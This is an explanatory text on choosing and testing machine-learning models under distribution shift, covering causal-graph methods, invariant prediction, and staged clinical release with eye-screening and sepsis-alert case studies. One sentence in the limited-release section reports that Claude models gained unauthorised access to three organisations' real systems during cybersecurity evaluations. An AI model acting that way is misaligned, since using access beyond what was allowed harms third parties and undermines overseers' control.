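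Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always pick the better model. If two models disagree about even one input, a new domain could consist only of that input. Either model could be the better one there, depending on the correct answer, and the training domains may not reveal that answer. A rule can still work well for the kinds of change that usually occur, but the team needs evidence about those changes.

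In a real application, the team can often obtain some labelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. The eye programme can use labelled photographs from a community clinic to choose its model, as long as it keeps photographs of other patients for the final test.

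## Using known causal relations to choose a model

When two models have similar held-out scores, knowledge of how the data arose can sometimes help in choosing between them. For example, a doctor may know that a disease produces the same physical signs everywhere, but that each hospital has its own rules for ordering blood tests.

A causal graph is a diagram of known causal relations, with arrows showing which variables directly affect which others. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on the other, which is often a stronger claim than an arrow makes.

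### Two hospitals

Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have a disease. A physical sign matches the disease in 85% of cases at both hospitals: 85% of sick patients have it and 85% of healthy patients don't. The records also show whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. At Hospital 1, doctors order it mainly when they suspect the disease, so the order also matches the disease in 85% of cases. Doctors at Hospital 2 order it for a random half of their patients, so there it matches in only 50%. The graph is

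sign ← disease → test order ← hospital

At Hospital 1, a model that uses both the sign and the order is no more accurate than a model that uses only one. Among patients with the same disease status, the sign and the order are independent, so both are right in 0.85² = 72.25% of cases and both are wrong in 2.25%. In the other 25.5% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be right, so the model can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore 72.25% + 12.75% = 85%.

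| Model | Accuracy at Hospital 1 | Decisions that change when only the order changes | Accuracy at Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Test order only | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| Both, guessing when they disagree | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |

The three models can't be separated by held-out accuracy at Hospital 1, and log loss, which also scores the predicted probabilities, favours the wrong one. At Hospital 1, the model that uses both inputs has a log loss of 0.28, compared with 0.42 for the model that uses only the sign (lower is better). At Hospital 2, log loss rises to 0.62 for the model with both inputs and stays at 0.42 for the model with only the sign.

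A contrastive test that changes just the doctor's order reveals the difference using only unlabelled records from Hospital 1. In real records, a patient whose doctor never ordered the medical test has no result for it, so the tester also has to change everything that depends on the order, such as the result and the sample time. If the result carries information about the disease, removing it may rightly change the prediction.

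### Which relations should hold across sites

A graph also shows which relations should stay the same from site to site. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe the standard method. The team adds a node for the site, with an arrow to every variable that works differently there. A set of inputs then has the same relation to the label at every site if it blocks every path between the site and the label. The inputs block a path in either of two cases:

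- They include the middle variable of a chain (a → b → c) or a fork (a ← b → c) on the path.
- The path contains a collider, where two arrows meet (a → b ← c), and the inputs include neither the collider nor anything it affects.

In the example, the only path from hospital to disease runs through the test order, which is a collider. A model that uses only the sign leaves this path blocked, so a patient with the sign has an 85% chance of disease at both hospitals. Using the test order opens the path, so a patient with a test order has an 85% chance of disease at Hospital 1 but a 50% chance at Hospital 2.

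This conclusion depends on the missing arrow from hospital to disease. If only 10% of patients at Hospital 2 were sick, a patient with the sign would have a 39% chance of disease there, even though the sign's sensitivity and specificity would still be 85%. The team should then compare sensitivity and specificity instead of the chance of disease given the sign.

### Inputs that are stable under named changes

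In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) use the graph before training. The team names the relations that may change between sites, then removes the "vulnerable" inputs, which are those connected to the label by an unstable open path.

If no unmeasured cause affects two of the variables at once, Kostin and colleagues give a formula for the largest stable set:

stable inputs = all inputs − (effects of the label that work differently at the new site, and everything downstream of them)

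For the two hospitals, this removes the test order and keeps the sign. A team that kept only the causes of the disease would also have removed the sign, leaving the model with no inputs.

Sometimes the remedy is to add an input to the model. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) discusses predictions of death that depend on a hospital's policy for admitting patients to intensive care. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die on an ordinary ward and 8% in intensive care. A hospital that sends 90% of them to intensive care will record a death rate of 9.2%, and one that sends 10% will record 18.8%. A model trained at the first hospital would underestimate the danger of asthma at the second. If the model's inputs also include where each patient was treated, it can learn the rates of 20% and 8%, which hold at both hospitals. A model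 meant to help decide who goes to intensive care would have to predict the risk under each option.

### Testing for stable relations without a graph

If a team has data from several sites but no graph, it can search for sets of inputs whose relation to the label doesn't change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, do this in three steps:

1. For every set S of inputs, test whether the label depends on S in the same way at all sites, with the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
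2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject at level α.
3. Return only the inputs that appear in every set kept.

If S\* is the set of true direct causes and Ŝ is the set returned, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because S\* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, every input common to all the kept sets belongs to S\*. This requires that the site affect the label only through the inputs. The search also takes much longer as inputs are added, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets.

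In the two-hospital example, the method keeps the set containing only the sign. It also keeps the empty set, because half the patients at each hospital are sick. These sets have no input in common, so the method returns no inputs. That is the right answer to what causes the disease, since neither input does. A team choosing a predictor should instead use the most accurate set on the list from step 2.

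Comparing only the average error at each hospital can miss a problem with the model. If a team fits one model that predicts disease from test order to equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, the average error is zero at each because errors in opposite directions cancel. The variance of the errors still differs, at 0.16 for Hospital 1 and 0.28 for Hospital 2. The faster of the two procedures that Peters and colleagues propose compares both the mean and the variance.

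Passing the test is weak evidence if the sites are alike. If doctors at both training hospitals ordered the medical test only on suspicion, the order would pass, but the model would still fail at a third hospital with different ordering rules. With data from a single site, the method returns nothing.

### Why the direction of causation changes the test

Images and text have no separate column for each feature, so a team can't simply delete the unwanted one. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, instead define what it means for a model to ignore it. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a review when the model has to predict the type of product. If X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z, the requirement is

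f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Nobody observes the same review written with two different sentiments, but the requirement implies a statistical independence that a team can check in ordinary data if it has recorded Z. The specific independence depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The label affects the input | f(X) is independent of Z among cases with the same label |
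| The input affects the label, and a shared cause links Z with the label | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| The input affects the label, and the selection of cases creates a purely spurious link between Z and the label | f(X) is independent of Z among cases with the same label |

A tester who uses the wrong test can reject a good model. In the hospital example, the disease causes the sign, and Z is the test order. At Hospital 1, the model that uses only the sign classifies 74.5% of patients with a test order as sick, but only 25.5% of those without one. A tester who required predictions to be independent of the test order across all patients would reject this model, although it doesn't use the order. Among sick patients, the model classifies 85% as sick whether or not they have a test order, so it passes the right test.

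The mistake is also possible in the other direction. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, and readers decide this from the text. Half of the reviews are of books and are all positive, and the other half are of other products and are all negative. Half of each group is detailed. Readers vote for every review that is detailed or about a book. A model that looks only at detail predicts votes for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as it should. But among reviews that received votes, it predicts votes for all the negative ones and only half of the positive ones. Comparing only reviews with the same label would therefore make this model seem to rely on sentiment.

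Veitch and colleagues also use the independence in training. They minimise

prediction error + λ × penalty

where the penalty measures how far the model's outputs differ between values of Z, either overall or within each label. They fine-tuned BERT on clothing reviews in which a random variable Z changed the spelling of "the" and "a", and the star rating was the label. Here the label affects the text. Changing the spelling altered 1.4% of predictions with the best model trained on the within-label penalty, and 2.8% with the best one trained on the overall penalty. On real reviews, the overall penalty made models more sensitive to sentiment when they predicted the product category.

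When the link between sentiment and helpfulness reversed, an unpenalised model did worse than chance. The matching penalty improved accuracy on the shifted data but reduced it somewhat on data like the training set.

A model can satisfy the independence condition and still violate the requirement. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs a classifier whose internal representation is independent of the site within each label. The classifier makes no errors at the two training sites but fails at a third. This can happen when the distribution of the stable feature within a label differs between sites, for instance because one hospital's sick patients are more severely ill. A team that relies on this test should therefore record severity and compare equally ill patients.

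These independence measures can also help rank finished models. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that choosing models by conditional independence worked better than choosing by validation accuracy. That experiment used the paper's own training method, so it is only modest evidence that the same holds for other pipelines.

### The evidence against using only causes

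A common shortcut is to train only on features that cause the label, on the theory that causes affect the label the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had at least one training domain and a different test domain, such as another group of patients.

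The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the label and are hardly affected by it. "Arguably causal" features also include those that plausibly affect the label, even if it may affect them too. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status, while obesity was only arguably causal because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training domains.

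In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in the new domain, up to the margin of error, and models with the arguably causal features were more accurate than those with the causal features. The loss of accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all the features in 7 tasks. It was smaller with the causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common label.

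Five training methods designed to learn causal or invariant relations never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. The researchers also trained 468,000 more models to check the result, for example by removing features one at a time. The main exception was a task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause.

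This is strong evidence against keeping only known causes as a default for tabular data, but weaker evidence against using causal knowledge in general, because the causal models often used very few of the available features. They used 4 of 25 for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality, and in 7 tasks they did little more than predict the majority label. The comparison also did not test the stable set, which keeps effects of the label that work the same way at the new site. In all five tasks with features that the label affects, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

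### Replies and later studies

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the causal features in this study were often not stable. They examined three tasks with large gaps between the causal and all-feature models. Many features classified as causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most, while for many non-causal features this relation hardly changed. They conclude that features were misclassified or that unmeasured causes interfered.

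This is a better defense of the theory than of its use in practice. The labels came from a careful reading of the research, and most teams won't produce better ones. Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict the assumption that ordinary datasets meet the theory's conditions, not the theory itself.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

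where x is a cause, r is a group of other features, and s is the strength of their relation to y. In training, s = 1. If x and r are independent, the noise has a variance of 1, and b·r has a variance of v, the expected squared errors at a new site are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²v

cause only: 1 + s²v

These are equal at s = 0.5, whatever v is. With v = 1 they are:

| Strength s at the new site | All features | Cause only |
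|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

So dropping the other features helps only if their relation to the outcome loses more than half its strength. In most of the 16 tasks, the relation probably didn't weaken that much. At Hospital 2, the relation between test order and disease disappears.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, in which an unmeasured cause affects both the inputs and the label and varies between sites. The relation between inputs and label then changes even if every input is a true cause. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with the input within each site, but a regression on the combined data slopes downward. Extra features help when they carry information about the unmeasured cause. For example, a postcode may not cause illness,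 but it can partly stand in for unrecorded income.

Their slides for the conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, report accuracy with Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. For boosted decision trees in new domains, accuracy was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For three of the other four methods, accuracy was slightly higher with the arguably causal features than with all features. Leaving out only the features that have no plausible effect on the label therefore seems to lower accuracy little, while leaving out every doubtful one lowers it a lot.

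*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which favours causal methods, trained a model on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on older ones. The version restricted to causal variables remained accurate, but the version with all the variables did even better. *CAFE* (2026), which also favours causal methods, uses an approximate causal graph to guide which new features a program builds, without forbidding any. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. Features from one competing method did worse than the raw data in two of these three shifts. CAFE's results come from its developers, so they need independent confirmation.

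Nastl and Hardt name some applications where causal methods look more promising, such as predicting hospital mortality after a change in the clinical record system. In such cases the team knows which relation will change and why, as it does when a hospital has different rules for ordering tests.

### Wrong or incomplete graphs

The two-hospital graph has no arrow from hospital to sign. Suppose the sign is fever, and nurses at Hospital 2 give every patient a fever-lowering drug on arrival. The model that uses only the sign would still pass the test of changing the order, but it would miss many sick patients at Hospital 2.

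Labeled data from Hospital 2 can reveal the arrow missing from the causal graph. If the model catches 85 of 100 sick patients at Hospital 1 and 60 of 100 at Hospital 2, the gap is unlikely to be chance, so something besides the test order probably differs between the hospitals. If the team has no labels, it can still ask the nurses what happens before anyone measures a patient's temperature.

Unmeasured causes add uncertainty even when a team knows the graph. According to Kostin and colleagues, there may then be as many as 2^(d/4) largest stable sets for d inputs, instead of one. With 40 inputs, that is up to 1,024 candidates, and the team can't determine from the graph alone which of them predicts best.

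*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a method that learns from data which causal structure fits and therefore which independence to enforce. This could help a team that doesn't know whether the input affects the label or the reverse. But as Kostin and colleagues point out, no amount of data from the training sites can establish that a relation will also hold at a new site.

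### Choosing with partial knowledge

A team that is unsure of its causal graph can use each plausible version to generate candidate models. Kostin and colleagues give an example in which a model could predict skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms. The first symptom differs between populations with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether the second does. The team would train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then use a few labelled patients from the new population to choose between them.

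The number of labelled patients needed to choose between candidate models depends on how much their accuracy differs at the new hospital. In the hospital example, with 20 labelled patients from Hospital 2, the sign would outperform the test order about 99% of the time. If two models had accuracies of 85% and 83% and made independent errors, it would take about 1,800 patients for the better one to score higher 95% of the time. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful for large changes, where a few cases can confirm it.

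For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues describe a more efficient procedure than picking the candidate with the lowest error:

1. Train each candidate on the old site's data.
2. Split the labelled cases from the new site in two, and train a separate model on one half.
3. Discard candidates whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If none remain, use the model from the new site.
4. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those far from it, and repeat until nothing changes.

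When the gap in squared error is one tenth the size, simple selection can require 100 times as many cases, while this procedure requires about ten times as many. The researchers prove that no method can reliably do much better. The third step also protects against a wrong graph, because it removes candidates that fit the new site badly.

For other kinds of model, a team can apply the same precautions more simply:

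1. Ask staff at both sites to check the graph, particularly the missing arrows.
2. Remove an input only if someone can name how its relation to the label will change, and keep it as a candidate if they are unsure.
3. Include a model with all the inputs among the candidates.
4. Compare the candidates on labelled cases from the new site, and keep other cases for the final test.
5. Repeat the comparison when a routine in the graph changes, such as the rule for ordering tests.

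If the team can't get any labelled cases, it has to weigh two mistakes. In the simulated example with v = 1, dropping the other features when their relation holds doubles the squared error from 1 to 2. Keeping them when the relation reverses gives an error of 5, compared with 2 without them. A team that has good reason to expect a reversal, or can't tolerate the larger error, should drop them. Otherwise, the evidence from the 16 tasks favours keeping them.

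## Trials in live use and the decision to release

A model can pass every test on stored photographs and records and still fail in a clinic, because those tests leave out much of what happens there. Inputs have to arrive on time and in the right format. Staff have to fit the model into their day and decide whether to trust it. The model's output also changes what people do, which changes the data the team would later use to judge it.

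### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In 2020, Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. Results could take up to 10 weeks. Google had a model that recognised diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used this model in 11 clinics. Over eight months, they interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients. The nurses often took photographs in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another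 clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The model ran on a remote server, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours.

Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, so the imaginary eye-screening programme requires its model to refuse at least 95% of unreadable pictures, but it sets no limit on how many readable ones the model may refuse. If the model refused pictures from a fifth of the programme's 10,000 patients and the clinics sent all of those patients to the eye hospital, they would fill all 2,000 of its appointments. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers in Thailand changed the procedure so that an eye specialist first reviewed each rejected picture alongside the patient's records.

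Around the same time, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who re-read every picture as a safeguard, and its specificity was nearly the same as theirs. These figures leave out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph and don't reflect slow connections or wasted journeys. Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand and reports that it has supported more than 600,000 screenings.

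### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the patients with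 sepsis.

Only 843 of the flagged stays, or 12%, involved sepsis, and doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of those. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

Part of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its starting time. One of the researchers argues in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so without this exclusion the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already noticed the problem.

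In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each adjusted it. The second version did better than the first at all four.

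| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, first version to second | 0.65–0.84 across the sites, then 0.82 | then 0.85 | then 0.90 | then 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis excluded from the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases caught if the excluded patients count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

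The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own trial. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. That figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. A hospital that sees only that figure could easily overestimate how many patients the model protects.

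By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study did not test whether the alerts save lives.

### How a model changes its own test results

Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data while the second version was sending alerts to staff. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. An alert can therefore help produce the label that makes it count as correct.

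Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 130 of whom would meet the definition of sepsis even if no alert were sent. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 others whose organs are failing for a different reason, those patients also meet the definition. The share of correct alerts then rises from 13% to 18%, although the model has not become more accurate. If early treatment instead prevents organ damage in 30 of the original 130, those useful alerts count as false alarms and the share falls to 10%.

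The researchers argue that the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. This is reasonable evidence, though rates could also have stayed the same because two opposite effects cancelled out. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is much easier to run before anyone relies on a model.

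### Stages of release

A team can reduce these risks by giving the model influence gradually.

| Stage | What the team can measure | What it can't measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing or late inputs, accuracy, number of alerts | How staff and patients respond | The model misses a threshold, or inputs arrive too late to be useful |
| Limited release | Overrides, delays, extra work, misunderstandings | Rare harms, problems at other sites | A serious injury, or more alerts than staff can check |
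| Wider release | Outcomes compared with sites still waiting for the model | Very rare or long-delayed harms | Outcomes are worse than at the waiting sites |
| Monitoring | Changes in inputs, outputs and accuracy | What would have happened without the model | Inputs are missing, or performance leaves its set limits |

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, the model runs on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. The trial can reveal faults that didn't show up in tests on stored data. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a swollen kidney in an infant. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran on new patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format differed from those in the earlier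 data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The team built a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay for up to three days or for longer, and ran it silently on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024.

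| | Held-out test | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 77.6% |
| Short stays recognised | 79% | 70% |
| Long stays recognised | 91% | 82% |

Accuracy was 10 percentage points lower in live use than in the held-out test, a difference more than four times its standard error of about 2.3 points, although Rigny and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. A different mix of patients explains little of the fall. The published figures imply that about 63% of the live stays were long. On that mix, the model's accuracy would have been about 87% if it had recognised short and long stays as well as it did in the held-out test.

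The live accuracy may still be good enough for planning beds, since a model that always predicted a long stay would be right only 63% of the time. But the team would need to have decided before the trial what accuracy was good enough, and written down how large a drop would make it investigate.

The eye programme could turn its planned test on 3,000 patients into a silent trial by sending each photograph to the model as the nurse takes it, while human graders continue to make the decisions. This would add little cost and would also show how many photographs arrive late or not at all.

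Teams have little official guidance on how to run such trials. A review led by Adelaide University found huge variation in methods and measures, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

### Limited release

A silent trial can't show whether nurses will ignore correct warnings or stop looking carefully because they trust the model. The team can only find out by letting a few people use it. In the eye programme, one clinic might act on the model's decisions while a specialist re-reads every photograph the same day, as in the Thai study. The programme would record how often nurses override the model, how long patients wait and whether referred patients attend their appointments.

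Online services often test a new model by sending it a small share of their traffic. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and the company gives the new model 1% of them. The trial would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A two-day trial would reveal common failures but give only weak evidence about this one, which could affect ten people a day after full release.

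The company also needs a quick way to return to the old model. In *Your ML model passed every test* (2026), Pandey, an AI architect, recalls teams discovering during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals. He recommends rehearsing the rollback.

Testing an agent on live systems can cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during evaluations. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to a "configuration error".

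*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing an agent first in a silent phase, in which it cannot change any clinical records, and then in a pilot, in which it has limited permissions and a person approves its actions. A laboratory might first let the agent draft requests for additional stains on tissue samples, and let it submit requests itself only after staff have approved hundreds of drafts without finding a serious error.

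### Wider release and monitoring

If many clinics will get the model anyway, the team can choose at random which ones get it first and compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting. Comparing each clinic only with its own past gives weaker evidence, because a new nurse or a change in referral rules could also improve results.

Such experiments need many clinics, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of ρ between patients at the same clinic, the useful sample size is roughly

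total patients / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With six clinics, 500 patients at each and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.01, the 3,000 patients provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. Adding clinics therefore helps more than adding patients at the same clinics.

After release, the team can monitor some quantities immediately, such as the share of photographs the model rejects, but others depend on diagnoses that arrive weeks later. Suppose the model normally refers 20% of patients and a clinic screens 200 a week. Chance alone will rarely move the weekly rate outside the range 11.5% to 28.5%, which is three standard errors either side of 20%. If a fault raises the rate to 25%, a single week will probably look normal, but the average over four weeks will be about 3.5 standard errors above 20%. The team should therefore check both weekly and monthly figures.

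An unusual figure may mean that a clinic has started seeing sicker patients rather than that the model has become worse. The team should still agree in advance who will investigate and when the model must be switched off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside predefined limits. It is not clear how often hospitals follow such advice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

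### Turning failures into new tests

Pandey recommends turning every incident in live use into new test cases, so that the same failure can't return unnoticed in a later version. A single example is rarely enough. If the model misses disease in a dim photograph, the eye programme should:

1. Save the photograph, the model's version and the conditions in the clinic.
2. Find the cause, for example by taking pictures of the same eye in dim and normal light.
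3. Write a requirement, such as a minimum sensitivity in dim rooms.
4. Collect more cases with the same cause, from several clinics.
5. Use some of the cases to fix the model and keep the others for the stress test.

Without the second step, the team might add dim photographs to the suite when the real problem was a dirty lens.

The Thai study also shows that curtains, a faster connection or a specialist's review of rejected pictures may help more than a new model. The next live trial should then test the model with whichever change is made.

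### Checking forecasts after release

Before release, the team should write down forecasts of quantities it can count afterwards, with a range for each. The eye programme might predict that the model will reject 8% of photographs, with a 90% range of 6% to 10%. If the model then rejects 21% in the clinics, the test photographs were probably unrepresentative, and the programme should also doubt other forecasts based on them.

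Over many forecasts, the team can check whether its ranges are too narrow. About 18 of 20 outcomes should fall inside their 90% ranges. If only 12 do, either the team is overconfident or one shared cause, such as the wrong mix of patients, made several forecasts wrong at once. The team should also check whether its forecasts are more accurate than assuming nothing will change, as researchers did for deployment simulation.

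Missed cases are harder to count, because the hospital examines only the patients whom the model refers. Suppose the eye programme's model catches 900 of 1,000 patients with disease and raises 1,080 false alarms. It clears the other 8,020 people, 100 of whom have disease. If graders re-read a random 2,000 of the cleared photographs, they will find about 25 missed cases, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points.

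*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's system after deployment, using about 1% of a hospital's photographs. That share can be enough for a very large programme, but 1% of the eye programme's cleared patients is 80 people, and graders would expect to find only one missed case among them.

### European and American rules

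The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and to monitor them after release. For high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, it also sets conditions for real-world trials before release. The developer needs a test plan approved by the national authority and usually the informed consent of participants, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. A trial can last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. Clinical studies of medical devices come under separate EU device law.

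In the United States, a silent trial usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. But the ethics board must decide whether the system is a medical device, which would bring further requirements. The guide also says teams must document stress tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before they apply for the next stage. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices advises manufacturers to plan how to monitor performance after release.

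Approval for sale does not establish that a product will work in a particular clinic. The trade journal Retinal Physician makes this point about eye-screening systems, several of which are approved in Europe or the United States.

### The release decision

The team should decide before the trials which results would prevent release. Pandey describes a one-page list of six checks, each with a named owner and a pass-or-fail criterion. His advice comes from experience rather than a controlled study, but it addresses a weakness of large evaluations, in which a good average can hide a failed requirement that nobody is responsible for noticing.

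When results conflict, the team should give most weight to the test best suited to the question. For estimating how often the model rejects photographs, a silent trial on 3,000 patients is better evidence than a simulation. But the trial provides almost no information about a failure that occurs once in a million cases, so the team has to rely on searches and rare-event estimates for that. A dangerous failure found in simulation therefore still needs attention even if it did not appear in the live trial.

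The team then has to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the risk of not releasing the model. Suppose the model detects the disease in 270 of 300 patients who have it. Its true sensitivity is then probably between about 87% and 93%, which means it would miss 70 to 130 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. If human graders currently miss 150, the model is probably an improvement even if it misses 130. If they miss 80, the trial is too small to show that the model would make patients safer, although faster results might still justify a limited release.

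The eye programme should keep using human graders wherever a risk has not been measured, as with patients who have had laser treatment, until a separate test supports a wider release.

The developers should present the evidence, but someone responsible for the patients should decide whether to release the model, because the developers have an interest in releasing it. That person should record which risks the programme has accepted and why, and ask the clinics' staff and patients whether they find those risks acceptable. A nurse who sees the model failing should be able to stop using it without waiting for the decision-maker's approval.
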